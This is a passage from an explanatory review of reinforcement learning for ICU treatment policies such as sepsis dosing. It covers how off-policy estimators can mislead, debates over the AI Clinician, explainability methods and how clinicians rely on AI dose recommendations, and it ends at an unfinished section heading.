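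A "doubly robust" estimate is right on average if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are right. If the model had correctly predicted 50, there would be no gap to correct, so wrong probabilities would not bias the estimate. If the model predicts 60 and researchers also put the clinicians' probability at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the correction is only −6.25 and the estimate is still too high, at 53.75.

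Over a long illness, the estimate depends mostly on the model. Once a patient's treatment differs from the policy's, the ratio becomes zero and the model's prediction replaces everything that follows. If 60% of treatments match the policy's at each of ten steps and the only reward comes at the end, the final outcomes of about 994 in 1,000 patients are not used in the correction, although they may have helped to train the model.

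With the rewards and discount used in the sepsis experiment by Gottesman and colleagues, a value of about 30 corresponded to the clinicians' 21% mortality, and a value of 50 meant that nobody died. A model learned from the records gave values as high as 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to become much shorter. A weighted doubly robust estimate that used this model suggested that the learned policy was better than the clinicians. A form of weighted importance sampling (WIS) that did not use the model showed no clear advantage.

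### The dispute over the AI Clinician

In 2018, the AI Clinician's creators relied on weighted importance sampling (WIS) to estimate that their policy would outperform clinicians. Three of them, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had also co-written Gottesman's paper, which appeared a few months earlier and described every form of importance sampling it tested as unreliable for sepsis.

In February 2019, Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician. In most of their repeated analyses, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians, and they argued that whatever raised that policy's score could also explain the AI Clinician's estimated advantage. They also described a patient with low blood pressure for whom their version of the system recommended questionable doses, criticised the four-hour time steps, and doubted the quality of the data used for external testing.

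*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied a month later. Komorowski and colleagues objected that Jeter's team had used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs, so the data left out the decision whether to start a drug. They argued that a single patient from that model provides no evidence about the AI Clinician. They agreed that four-hour intervals are coarse and called them an initial compromise.

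These objections are reasonable, and Jeter's analysis was not a replication. The reply on the no-drug policy is less convincing. Komorowski and colleagues explained that when WIS scores that policy, it discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves the healthiest patients. They argued that this could not explain their own result, because a policy with this bias would mostly recommend no drugs, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than clinicians gave. But the AI Clinician learned its doses from a table of transition probabilities, before WIS scored the policy. The selection of healthier patients happens during scoring, and it can also inflate the score of a policy that gives drugs.

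They gave two further pieces of evidence. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment. Most recommendations therefore had some precedent, but 5% is very little for evaluation. If clinicians follow a recommendation 5% of the time, only one patient in 400 receives the recommended treatment twice in a row. They also used their table to simulate 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy, and it predicted a mortality of 22.47%, compared with the actual 22.5%. The table therefore reproduces mortality under ordinary care well, but this does not test its predictions for other kinds of care.

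Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is very difficult. They described their system, the AI Clinician, as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device and called for prospective testing. The two sides of the exchange still disagreed about how much weight to give the WIS estimate, and the historical records could not settle that disagreement.

### Random policies that beat trained ones

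Luo and colleagues tested how much such conclusions depend on the choice of estimator and reward. They compared ten policies using nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five policies ignored the patient's condition, one used supervised learning to imitate clinicians, and four came from reinforcement learning.

One of the rewards was based on NEWS2, an early warning score calculated from vital signs. It subtracted up to 1 point per step according to the score and another point for death, so values closer to zero are better. The clinicians' actual average on the test set was −4.39. These are some of the estimates for the other policies:

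| Policy | WIS | WIS, average of 100 resampled test sets | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses drawn at their overall frequency in the records | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 |
| All 25 treatments equally likely | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| Never any drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Always the highest doses | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
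| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −5.31 | −0.51 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −5.41 | −1.54 |

On plain WIS, choosing doses at random scored higher than the clinicians and every trained policy. On the doubly robust estimate, giving every patient the highest doses came second. Every doubly robust value, even the one for never treating, was also far better than the clinicians' actual result, so these values aren't credible estimates of patient outcomes. Luo and colleagues attribute this to errors in both the model of clinicians' choices and the model of values.

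The DQN scored well in all three columns, but it rarely chose the same treatments as the clinicians. Its F1 score for predicting their treatments was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for CQL. With so little agreement, WIS has few comparable patients to base its estimate on, so the high score is weak evidence that the DQN's policy is better than the clinicians'.

The ranking also changed with the reward. The DQN came first most often across the measures with the NEWS2 reward, and CQL did with a reward for survival. With the SOFA reward, imitation of clinicians came first more often than any reinforcement learning policy. The survival reward gave more sensible results, since trained policies generally scored above the random and fixed-dose ones.

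Luo and colleagues used a single linear layer for their trained policies for simplicity, so the table is poor evidence about which deep network is best. The problem with the estimators remains, because a random policy involves no training. Luo and colleagues recommend that every study include policies such as never treating or random dosing as a check. If one of these scores above the clinicians, the estimator is probably unreliable for that dataset.

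*Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record* (Luo, 2025) later used this check to choose an estimator for insulin dosing in intensive care, and selected a combination of several resampled WIS estimates. By that measure, the learned policies were comparable to clinicians, whereas many earlier studies had reported improvements.

Other recent studies report results from several estimators. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses WIS, FQE, a weighted doubly robust estimate and simulated patients from a learned model, because these methods have different biases and variances. It limits extreme weights by mixing 5% uniformly random choice into the estimated clinicians' policy. With 25 treatments, this would keep every probability above 0.2%, so no single step could multiply a weight by more than 500. *Evaluating Offline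 Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* compares behaviour cloning, CQL and BCQ using WIS and FQE. All three policies gave more vasopressor when blood pressure was lower, as a doctor would expect, but the estimates of their value had overlapping confidence intervals and varied too much to rank them.

Agreement between estimators is reassuring only if they can fail independently. Pei and colleagues restrict each policy to treatments that have enough support under an estimate of the clinicians' policy, then evaluate the restricted policy with both FQE and the doubly robust estimator. The restriction keeps the importance weights from becoming too large, but an error in the estimate of the clinicians' policy can affect both results. Both results also apply to the restricted policy rather than the original one.

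### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee's study shows that an apparent improvement can pass the usual statistical tests yet depend on how researchers define the reward. The study used data from 44,894 patients in a Korean stroke registry. The policy chose among six combinations of drugs that prevent blood clots, with or without a statin, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability after three months, measured on the modified Rankin Scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

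With this standard reward, FQE estimated the CQL policy's value at 0.0069 above the clinicians' (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for early neurological deterioration, the gain rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 reward units, so even the larger gain is only about 0.06 points per patient.

Rhee suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients were on arrival. A separate model therefore predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and explained about 70% of the variation. The new final reward was the difference between prediction and outcome:

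r = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

Suppose a patient with a severe stroke has a predicted score of 4 and ends at 3, while a patient with a mild stroke has a predicted score of 1 and ends at 2. A reward based on disability alone is −0.50 for the first patient and −0.33 for the second, so the second seems to have done better. Subtracting the prediction changes the rewards to +0.17 for the first patient and −0.17 for the second.

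| Reward | Estimated gain over clinicians | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| Standard, with deterioration penalty | 0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| Severity removed from final reward | 0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Severity removed from final reward and penalty | 0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |

With disability after one year as the reward, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee calls the problem "reward-embedded confounding", but that name may not fit exactly. Subtracting a number fixed before treatment changes the value of every policy by the same amount for a given patient, so it cannot alter a true difference between two policies. The gain probably shrank because FQE did not separate severity from the effect of treatment. Other changes may also have contributed, since the standard reward included a penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery,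 and changing the reward changed the learned policy. Either way, a real advantage should not depend so heavily on whether the reward includes severity at admission.

The subtraction could also remove some real treatment benefit. Rhee estimates this loss at no more than 27%. Correcting for a 27% loss would raise the gain from 0.0033 to about 0.0045, which is still very small. The p-values are probably less precise than they look, because the 15 evaluations behind each one shared many of the same patients.

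A common sensitivity check, the E-value, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain away a result. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of about 18, which makes the gain seem very robust. However, Rhee calculated the E-value from the ratio of the gain to its standard error, so a tiny gain can have a high E-value if the estimate appears precise.

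WIS was also uninformative. Each patient had only two decisions, but the effective sample size was still only 0.21% of the number of patients because clinicians used some options far more than others. For example, nearly 59% of patients received two antiplatelet drugs and 1.7% received only one. The registry's hospitals also follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for improvement. The null result therefore doesn't rule out useful policies for other decisions or in hospitals where treatment varies more.

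### What simulators can add

In a simulator, researchers can compare a policy's true results with the estimate from recorded data. This tests the estimator as well as the policy.

Simulators also let researchers vary one difficulty at a time. Luo's thesis presents DTR-Bench, which simulates chemotherapy, combined chemotherapy and radiotherapy, sepsis and blood glucose control. It can add measurement noise, missing values and differences in how patients respond to drugs. Common algorithms performed inconsistently under these variations, so a good result in one setting did not reliably carry over to another.

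Results from a simulator apply to the patients its designers describe. If its equations leave out fluid collecting in the lungs, a policy that gives too much fluid will do well. Most medical simulators also use fixed time steps. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) criticises the simulators DTR-Bench, EpiCare and ICU-Sepsis for this. Its own simulator lets the time between decisions vary, and combines a simplified physiological equation with a neural network fitted to MIMIC-III records. The sepsis version tracks six variables and three treatments.

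Fitting a simulator to hospital records makes it more realistic but brings back confounding. If it were fitted to the earlier example of 200 patients with hidden differences in severity, it would predict better outcomes at the low vasopressor dose. A policy of always choosing that dose would then perform well in the simulator, even though it would harm real patients.

MedGym can also fit a separate model to each patient, using only that patient's record. Such a model has no data on how the patient would respond to doses they never received, so it must rely on its built-in equation or extrapolate. Good performance in such a simulator mainly shows that a policy works if the simulator models the drugs' effects correctly.

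### When would the results justify a trial?

Historical records alone cannot show that a learned policy is better than clinicians, because no estimator can rule out an unrecorded cause of both treatment and outcome. The records can give good reason to test a policy in a trial, but the requirements for moving to a trial should be strict enough that a policy that chose doses at random would fail them.

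The policy should have a clinically meaningful advantage over clinicians on patients held out from both training and tuning. Weighted importance sampling or a doubly robust estimate should agree with fitted Q evaluation on the direction of the difference, and its confidence interval should exclude zero. Never treating, always giving the highest dose and choosing at random should all score below the clinicians on the same estimators. The policy's advantage should also remain when baseline severity is removed from the reward and after reasonable changes to the state and time steps.

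The effective sample size has to be large in absolute terms. Rhee suggests at least 10% of the patients, but 10% of 1,000 is only 100. Even the 1,275 patients calculated earlier for a standard error of one percentage point are barely enough to detect a two-point improvement. If the effective sample size were 10% of the test patients, reaching 1,275 would require 12,750 test patients. For a fixed policy with 60% agreement at each of ten steps, it would require about 211,000.

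This favours policies that make few decisions and seldom depart from usual care, as Gottesman and colleagues recommend. Doctors can then review each departure and judge whether an unrecorded reason could explain the result. The diuretic policy in the previous section comes closest to this standard. Its estimated advantage is still based on few deaths and may be confounded, but a trial could test the one change it recommends.

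A sepsis policy that chooses among 25 treatments every four hours is much further from meeting these requirements. Researchers could instead find one way such a policy often differs from clinicians, such as starting vasopressors earlier in a defined group of patients, and evaluate only that change. This would leave far more patients to compare, and a trial would show whether the change helps.

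## Can a neural network's treatment recommendation be explained?

A doctor who receives a dose recommendation from a deep Q-network may want to know which measurements led to it, why the network ranks this dose above another, and which past patients support that ranking. These questions need different methods. Most of the methods are post-hoc explanations, which use a separate calculation after training to explain the network's output. The alternative is an interpretable policy, such as a short decision tree, which is simple enough to read directly.

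### Why a Q-value is harder to explain than a risk score

A hospital can check a mortality model against patient outcomes. If the model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of death, about 30 of them should die. A Q-value is a prediction that assumes the policy makes every later decision. Nobody has followed that policy, so there are no patient outcomes to compare with the prediction. The prediction also depends on all the later doses, which the network does not output.

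In practice, Q-values behave much like severity scores. Raghu and colleagues found that the Q-values learned from physicians' decisions were associated with mortality in 3,580 test patients. They suggested that this association might explain why their model learned a good policy.

A list of the factors that best predict a patient's outcome can be a poor explanation of the recommended dose. In the colitis study by Li and colleagues, the strongest predictor of relapse was how reliably patients took their medication, but the learned policy raised the treatment intensity as a stool marker of inflammation rose. Similarly, in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, Yu and Huang (2023) used a small tree to find the variables most closely related to sepsis deaths. It selected blood oxygen and clotting time, which they added to the reward. This makes the training goal easier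 to understand, but a deep Q-network still chooses the doses.

### Explaining a value and explaining a choice

The earlier example of two vasopressor doses, whose Q-values depended on lactate, can be extended to include age and mean arterial pressure:

Q(low dose) = 64 − 8 × (lactate − 2) − 1.2 × (age − 65) + 0.2 × (pressure − 77)

Q(high dose) = 61 − 5 × (lactate − 2) − 1.2 × (age − 65) + 0.1 × (pressure − 77)

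The average patient is 65 years old, with a lactate of 2.0 mmol/L and a blood pressure of 77 mmHg. The patient in question is 80, with a lactate of 4.2 and a pressure of 62. The network predicts 25.4 for the low dose and 30.5 for the high dose, so it recommends the high dose.

Shapley values divide such a prediction among the inputs. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the share of input i as:

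φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

Here n is the number of inputs, C is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. In words, the method reveals the inputs one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much the output changes when it reveals input i. If average values stand in for unknown inputs, each share in this example is simply the input's term in the formula:

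| | Low dose | High dose | High minus low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | 64.0 | 61.0 | −3.0 |
| Lactate of 4.2 | −17.6 | −11.0 | +6.6 |
| Age of 80 | −18.0 | −18.0 | 0 |
| Pressure of 62 | −3.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| This patient | 25.4 | 30.5 | +5.1 |

Age lowers both doses' Q-values by 18 points, so it has no effect on the choice, but it would come first in an explanation of the high dose's Q-value. The right-hand column explains the choice. The low dose's Q-value would normally be 3 points higher, but this patient's lactate and blood pressure more than offset that difference. Because Q-values differ much more between patients than between doses, explanations of a single Q-value will mostly list signs of severe illness.

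Shapley values are linear, so subtracting the columns gives each input's share of the difference between the doses' estimated values. A dueling network makes it easier to separate the effect of the dose from the patient's condition, because its estimate of the condition is the same for every dose and cancels out in the subtraction.

Comparing two doses answers the question "Why not action a instead of a′?", which *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* gives as a typical question from users. The comparison can also show what would change the recommendation. For this patient, the two doses have equal values at a lactate of 2.5, so the network would recommend the low dose below that level. Knowing this, a doctor can check when the last lactate test was done.

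However, the explanation can give precise reasons for a difference that is only noise. If each Q-value has an error of 5 points, the difference of 5.1 has an error of about 7. The shares still add up exactly, and the doctor cannot tell from them that the preference may be due to chance. The doctor cannot detect confounding from them either, because an explanation that accurately describes what the network learned includes whatever it learned wrongly.

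Beechey and colleagues separate explanations of a policy's choices from those of its predictions and outcomes. To explain a choice, they divide the probability of selecting a treatment among the patient's measurements. Suppose the network recommends the high dose to 20% of all patients, 40% of those with a pressure of 62 and everyone with a lactate of 4.2. For a patient with both values, lactate accounts for ½ × [(1 − 0.2) + (1 − 0.4)], or 0.7, of the rise from 0.2 to 1, and pressure for 0.1. In an earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same team points out that dividing up a Q-value explains only the network's predictions.

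To explain how a piece of information affects outcomes, researchers need to know how patients would fare if the policy lacked it. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a modified policy that ignores some inputs in one state and acts normally everywhere else. In a game, researchers can run both policies and compare the results. With hospital records, they would have to estimate the difference using off-policy evaluation, which has the problems described in the previous section.

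### Rankings of important inputs

Many studies rank the variables that influence the whole policy instead of explaining the recommendation for each patient. A common method is permutation importance, which shuffles one variable among patients and measures how much the network's output changes. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) applied it to a dueling double DQN with 48 variables. The most influential ones included systolic blood pressure, arterial pH, sodium and INR, a measure of clotting. Such a ranking can reveal something odd, such as the high position of sodium in a model for fluids and vasopressors. If researchers measure changes in Q-values, the ranking mostly shows what makes patients ill. To see what drives the decisions, they need to measure changes in the recommended dose.

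Ranking a sepsis policy's inputs by their effect on its decisions revealed a possible weakness that its survival score did not show. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, trained a network on ICU-Sepsis, a simulator with 716 patient states built from MIMIC-III. The network achieved 87.51% survival, which exact calculation showed to be the maximum for any policy in this simulator. However, the fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important input in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's organ function, which might fail outside the simulator.

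That interpretation is plausible but not certain. Lu and colleagues found that sepsis policies became much more aggressive when earlier doses were left out of their inputs, so some reliance on previous doses is reasonable. But the simulator has only 716 possible inputs, and the network first learned to copy the best treatment for each, so it may have used the previous dose mainly to recognise which state it was in. The ranking alone cannot show which explanation is right, but it gives researchers something specific to test.

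Correlated measurements cause a further problem for both rankings and Shapley values. The SOFA score is partly calculated from blood pressure and creatinine. If a method varies these inputs independently, it tests the network on impossible patients, such as one with failing kidneys and a SOFA score of zero. Beechey and colleagues mostly average over realistic combinations instead, but then an input the network never uses can get credit because it is correlated with one the network does use. A doctor would have to know which of these two methods produced the explanation.

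### Which past patients support the dose?

One way to explain a recommendation is to find similar patients in the records. *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) combines a DQN with a policy that looks up a patient's nearest neighbours, keeps the survivors and follows the pattern of their treatments. This is easy to explain, but leaving out the patients who died can be misleading. Suppose 48 of 60 similar patients survived on the low dose and 18 of 20 on the high dose. Of the survivors, 73% received the low dose, although the survival rate was higher on the high dose (90%, compared with 80%). A doctor needs to see how many patients received each dose and how many of them died.

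Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, instead measure how much a result depends on each record. The influence of transition j on a policy's estimated value v is:

Iⱼ = v₋ⱼ − v

Here v₋ⱼ is the estimate without that transition. The same calculation works for a single Q-value. Suppose the high dose's value of 30.5 is the average from ten similar records, and one of them, from a patient who recovered, contributes 98. Removing that record changes the average by (30.5 − 98) / 9 = −7.5, to 23.0. This is below the low dose's 25.4, so the recommendation depends on one patient.

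Gottesman and colleagues tested the method on patients with dangerously low blood pressure in MIMIC-III. They used 346 patients to learn a policy and another 346, with 6,863 transitions, to evaluate it. The policy recommended the most common treatment among the 50 nearest neighbours. An intensive care doctor examined the six transitions that each changed the estimated value by more than 5%.

One transition had an influence of 29%. The patient's blood pressure had suddenly dropped, but nobody treated it, and the patient was alert with normal urine output. The doctor concluded that the reading was either wrong or a brief, harmless dip. When the team replaced the reading with the patient's last normal value, the transition was no longer influential. In another transition, treatment seemed to come one step late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. That correction is more debatable,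 because hospital treatment sometimes really is late.

The method is good at finding isolated errors, and six cases are few enough for a doctor to review. It cannot find a bias that runs through all the records, such as a missing sign of severity, because then no single transition has much influence. The exact formulas apply to nearest-neighbour and linear models, so for a neural network, researchers would have to retrain without each record in turn or use an approximation.

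### Fitting a decision tree to the network

Researchers can also train a decision tree to copy the network's recommendations, then read the tree instead of the network. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) did this for a DQN with 38,531 weights that had learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. Much smaller trees kept the pole up as well as the network did. That task has two actions and a few inputs, so its policy is far easier to summarise than one for treating sepsis.

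In the vasopressor example, a tree might recommend the high dose only if lactate is above 3.0. It agrees with the network about the 80-year-old. For a patient with the same low pressure and a lactate of 2.7, the network slightly prefers the high dose but the tree recommends the low one, so the tree's rule doesn't explain the network's recommendation. Even if a tree agreed with the network in 90% of decisions, and its disagreements were independent, it would match the network at all 18 steps of a sepsis record for only 15% of patients. If it agreed every time, the hospital could use the tree instead of the network.

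### Two networks with different reasons

Explanations can also depend on the random seed, even when the recommendation stays the same. Low blood pressure and high lactate often occur together, so the records may not show which of them should determine the dose. Suppose a second network, trained from another seed, has the same estimated value and also scores the high dose 5.1 points higher. In this network, lactate might contribute only 1.2 points to the difference and pressure 6.9.

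The reasons for a recommendation matter when the patient's condition changes. If the pressure returns to 77 while lactate stays at 4.2, the first network still scores the high dose 3.6 points above the low dose, but the second now scores the low dose 1.8 points above the high dose. Comparing their recommendations for the original patient would not have revealed this difference.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate the same expert in a simulated taxi that has to carry passengers without running out of fuel. For a task of five journeys, 82 of the networks behaved identically in every situation that could arise, but they did not all rank their inputs the same way. In the rankings that more than one network shared, the same input always came first and the disagreements were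 lower down. When the team tested five of these networks on seven journeys, their chances of finishing ranged from 0 to 100%.

Recent studies of prediction models have measured the instability more directly. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared Shapley rankings of 47 inputs across 190 pairs of seeds. The average correlation between rankings was 0.92 for a linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for tree ensembles. Different types of model disagreed more about the most important inputs, sharing on average only about three of their top five, although their accuracies were within four percentage points of each other.

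In medicine, retraining a model can change the prediction itself. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) retrained models on simulated data and on GUSTO-I, a dataset of heart attack patients. Neural networks with similar overall accuracy gave the same patient different risk estimates after retraining, and logistic regression was consistently more stable. None of these studies tested a sepsis DQN, so they don't show how unstable one would be. Bootstrapping adds a source of instability to a Q-network, so there is little reason to expect it to be more stable than the models they tested.

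### Testing the response to a sicker patient

Researchers can also change a patient's data and see whether the recommended dose changes in a medically sensible direction. Hangqi Ren and Junyi Liao presented such a test, the Counterfactual Clinical Audit, in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* at the American Medical Informatics Association's annual symposium on 8 November 2026. The audit alters measurements such as lactate and compares the model's response with the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines.

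An audit examined two models trained on MIMIC-III, both transformers, which are networks that process a patient's history as a sequence. As lactate rose, the Medical Decision Transformer lowered its recommended vasopressor dose, contrary to the guidelines. The other model combined conservative Q-learning with restrictions on its actions and a correction for how clinicians chose treatments, and its response to rising lactate was consistent with the guidelines. Prediction error and fitted Q-evaluation had not revealed this difference.

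When care shifts to comfort, doctors withdraw treatment from some dying patients with very high lactate. A model that imitates these records can learn to give less vasopressor to the sickest patients, including those who could recover. Ren and Liao call this failure "toxic mimicry". A list of important inputs might not expose it, because lactate would rank highly whether it raised or lowered the dose.

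The audit takes little effort and is easy for a doctor to understand, but failing it is more informative than passing it. Raising lactate alone can create a patient unlike any in the records, and lactate can rise for reasons that more vasopressor would not treat. A model can also change its recommendation in the right direction but by the wrong amount, or follow the guidelines when a different treatment would be better.

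### Should the policy be readable from the start?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that researchers should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones, because post-hoc explanations are likely to prolong bad practice and could cause serious harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people never try to build an interpretable model, and that high-stakes decisions probably never require an opaque one.

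This argument is especially strong for treatment policies trained on few patients. Doctors can read every rule before any patient receives a dose, and reject one that lowers vasopressors as shock gets worse. They can recognise a rule that depends on an outdated measurement or a local habit. With a post-hoc explanation, they have to trust both the network and the method that explains it. A small dataset rarely supports a complicated policy anyway. Lee and colleagues' diuretic policy was simple enough that they could describe the patients in each state where it departed from usual practice.

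Pace, Chan and van der Schaar (2022), in *POETREE*, tested how much accuracy a readable policy costs. Their method grows a decision tree that also carries forward a summary of the patient's history. At each split, the tree calculates the probability of going right from a weighted sum of the inputs. To make the tree readable, they keep only the largest weight at each split, which turns it into a simple threshold. They compared it with other models on two real datasets, and asked five British clinicians to rate from 0 to 10 how well they understood each model's decisions:

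| Model | Clinicians' rating | AUC, antibiotics in intensive care | AUC, brain scans for suspected dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tree without history | 9.3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| POETREE | 8.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

POETREE's AUC was no lower than the neural network's, although its probabilities for antibiotics were slightly less accurate. The simplest tree, which ignored the patient's history, was the easiest to understand, but its predictions for antibiotics were no better than chance.

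All these models predict what clinicians will do, and POETREE does not try to improve outcomes. The results show that a tree can describe medical practice about as well as a network, but with an AUC of 0.68, the description is not close. A mortality model that Battula, Winger and Srivastava presented at the same symposium gives similar evidence for risk prediction. It adds up separate contributions, so its explanations are exact, and it matched or beat standard models on most measures, with an AUC of 0.897 in MIMIC-IV. Neither study compares patient outcomes under a readable policy and an opaque one, so the effect of readability on treatment quality is still unknown.

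The opposing view is that evidence of benefit matters more than a readable rule. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation, at the hospital that supplied the data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to make a model trustworthy. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also opposes requiring post-hoc explanations, and notes that many AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration already use opaque models. It calls the false sense of insight that such explanations create "ersatz understanding" (quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*).

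Medicine has long accepted treatments on this basis. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. If a randomised trial showed that an opaque policy saved lives, refusing to use it because nobody could read it would lead to avoidable deaths. A readable policy can also be wrong in a way that seems reasonable. In the earlier example of 200 patients with hidden differences in severity, the rule "give the low vasopressor dose" is easy to read, but it would increase deaths.

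Rudin, like Ghassemi and colleagues, distrusts post-hoc explanations for important decisions. In practice, they disagree about whether validation can replace understanding. For a mortality model it often can, because another hospital's records show who died under the kind of care the model describes. Validating a new treatment policy, however, requires a trial. Until there is one, an opaque sepsis policy has neither the readable rules that Rudin asks for nor the validation that Ghassemi and colleagues would accept instead.

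When the dataset has a few hundred or a few thousand patients, an interpretable policy is the better candidate to test first, because doctors can remove its obvious errors beforehand and there is little evidence that a network would treat patients better. A network would be worth the loss of interpretability if it clearly outperformed the best interpretable policy on new patients, and continued to do so when retrained with different random seeds.

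## How do clinicians act on recommendations they cannot check?

Hospitals would most likely use a sepsis policy as decision support, with a program displaying a dose and a doctor deciding whether to give it. The effect on patients would depend on both the policy and the doctor's response. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Doctors can err by following bad advice (overreliance) or rejecting good advice (underreliance).

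People can distrust advice and still follow it, so asking how much they trust it is a poor substitute for measuring whether they follow it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 invented cases each, with advice written by a language model. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than in the correct advice, but they still accepted half of the wrong advice. They also rejected 16% of the correct advice. Raising their trust in the system as a whole would probably have led them to accept more of both.

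Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

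Those radiologists could compare each suggestion with the image in front of them. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify. A recommended sepsis dose is very hard to verify, because the outcome may come days later and nobody sees what another dose would have done.

### Safe and unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

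*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would stop dangerous sepsis advice from being followed. The 38 participants were intensive-care physicians in London, about half with less than five years' experience in the specialty. Each saw six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The patients had sepsis from common causes such as pneumonia, a urinary infection or a perforated bowel.

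The physician assessed the patient, prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior opinion. They then saw the AI's doses and four explanations on a screen, and could change the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the physician would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The answer helps distinguish doses the physician merely disagreed with from those that seemed dangerous.

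The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves. They defined unsafe ones as extreme overdoses or underdoses of one or both drugs, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and high blood pressure. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. Each physician received four safe and two unsafe recommendations, starting with a safe one to establish some trust.

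| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician would stop the AI's doses | 83% | 29% |
| Physician wanted a senior opinion afterwards | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in fluid dose | 40 mL/h | 80 mL/h |
| Average change in vasopressor dose | 0.08 µg/kg/min | 0.01 µg/kg/min |

According to the paper's abstract, physicians rejected unsafe advice 92% of the time, but that figure includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion without stopping the doses. In about 13 of the 76 cases, the physician would have let an extreme dose go ahead, and in about six of those the physician also did not ask for help.

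A doctor can also reject a dose and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured influence as:

(final dose − first dose) / (advised dose − first dose)

Suppose a doctor first prescribes 0.10 µg/kg/min of noradrenaline, the AI recommends 0.50, and the doctor settles on 0.18. The doctor has moved only a fifth of the way toward the AI's dose, which is an influence of 0.2, but the dose has almost doubled. In the experiment, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice.

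The 83% would probably be lower for real errors, because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme and the physicians had no time pressure. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that their labels are open to challenge, because there is no agreed right dose in sepsis and an unusually high or low dose might be better for some patients. Before seeing any advice, physicians with identical information prescribed widely different doses. Physicians who stopped a recommendation labelled "safe" were therefore not necessarily wrong.

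### What explanations and colleagues changed

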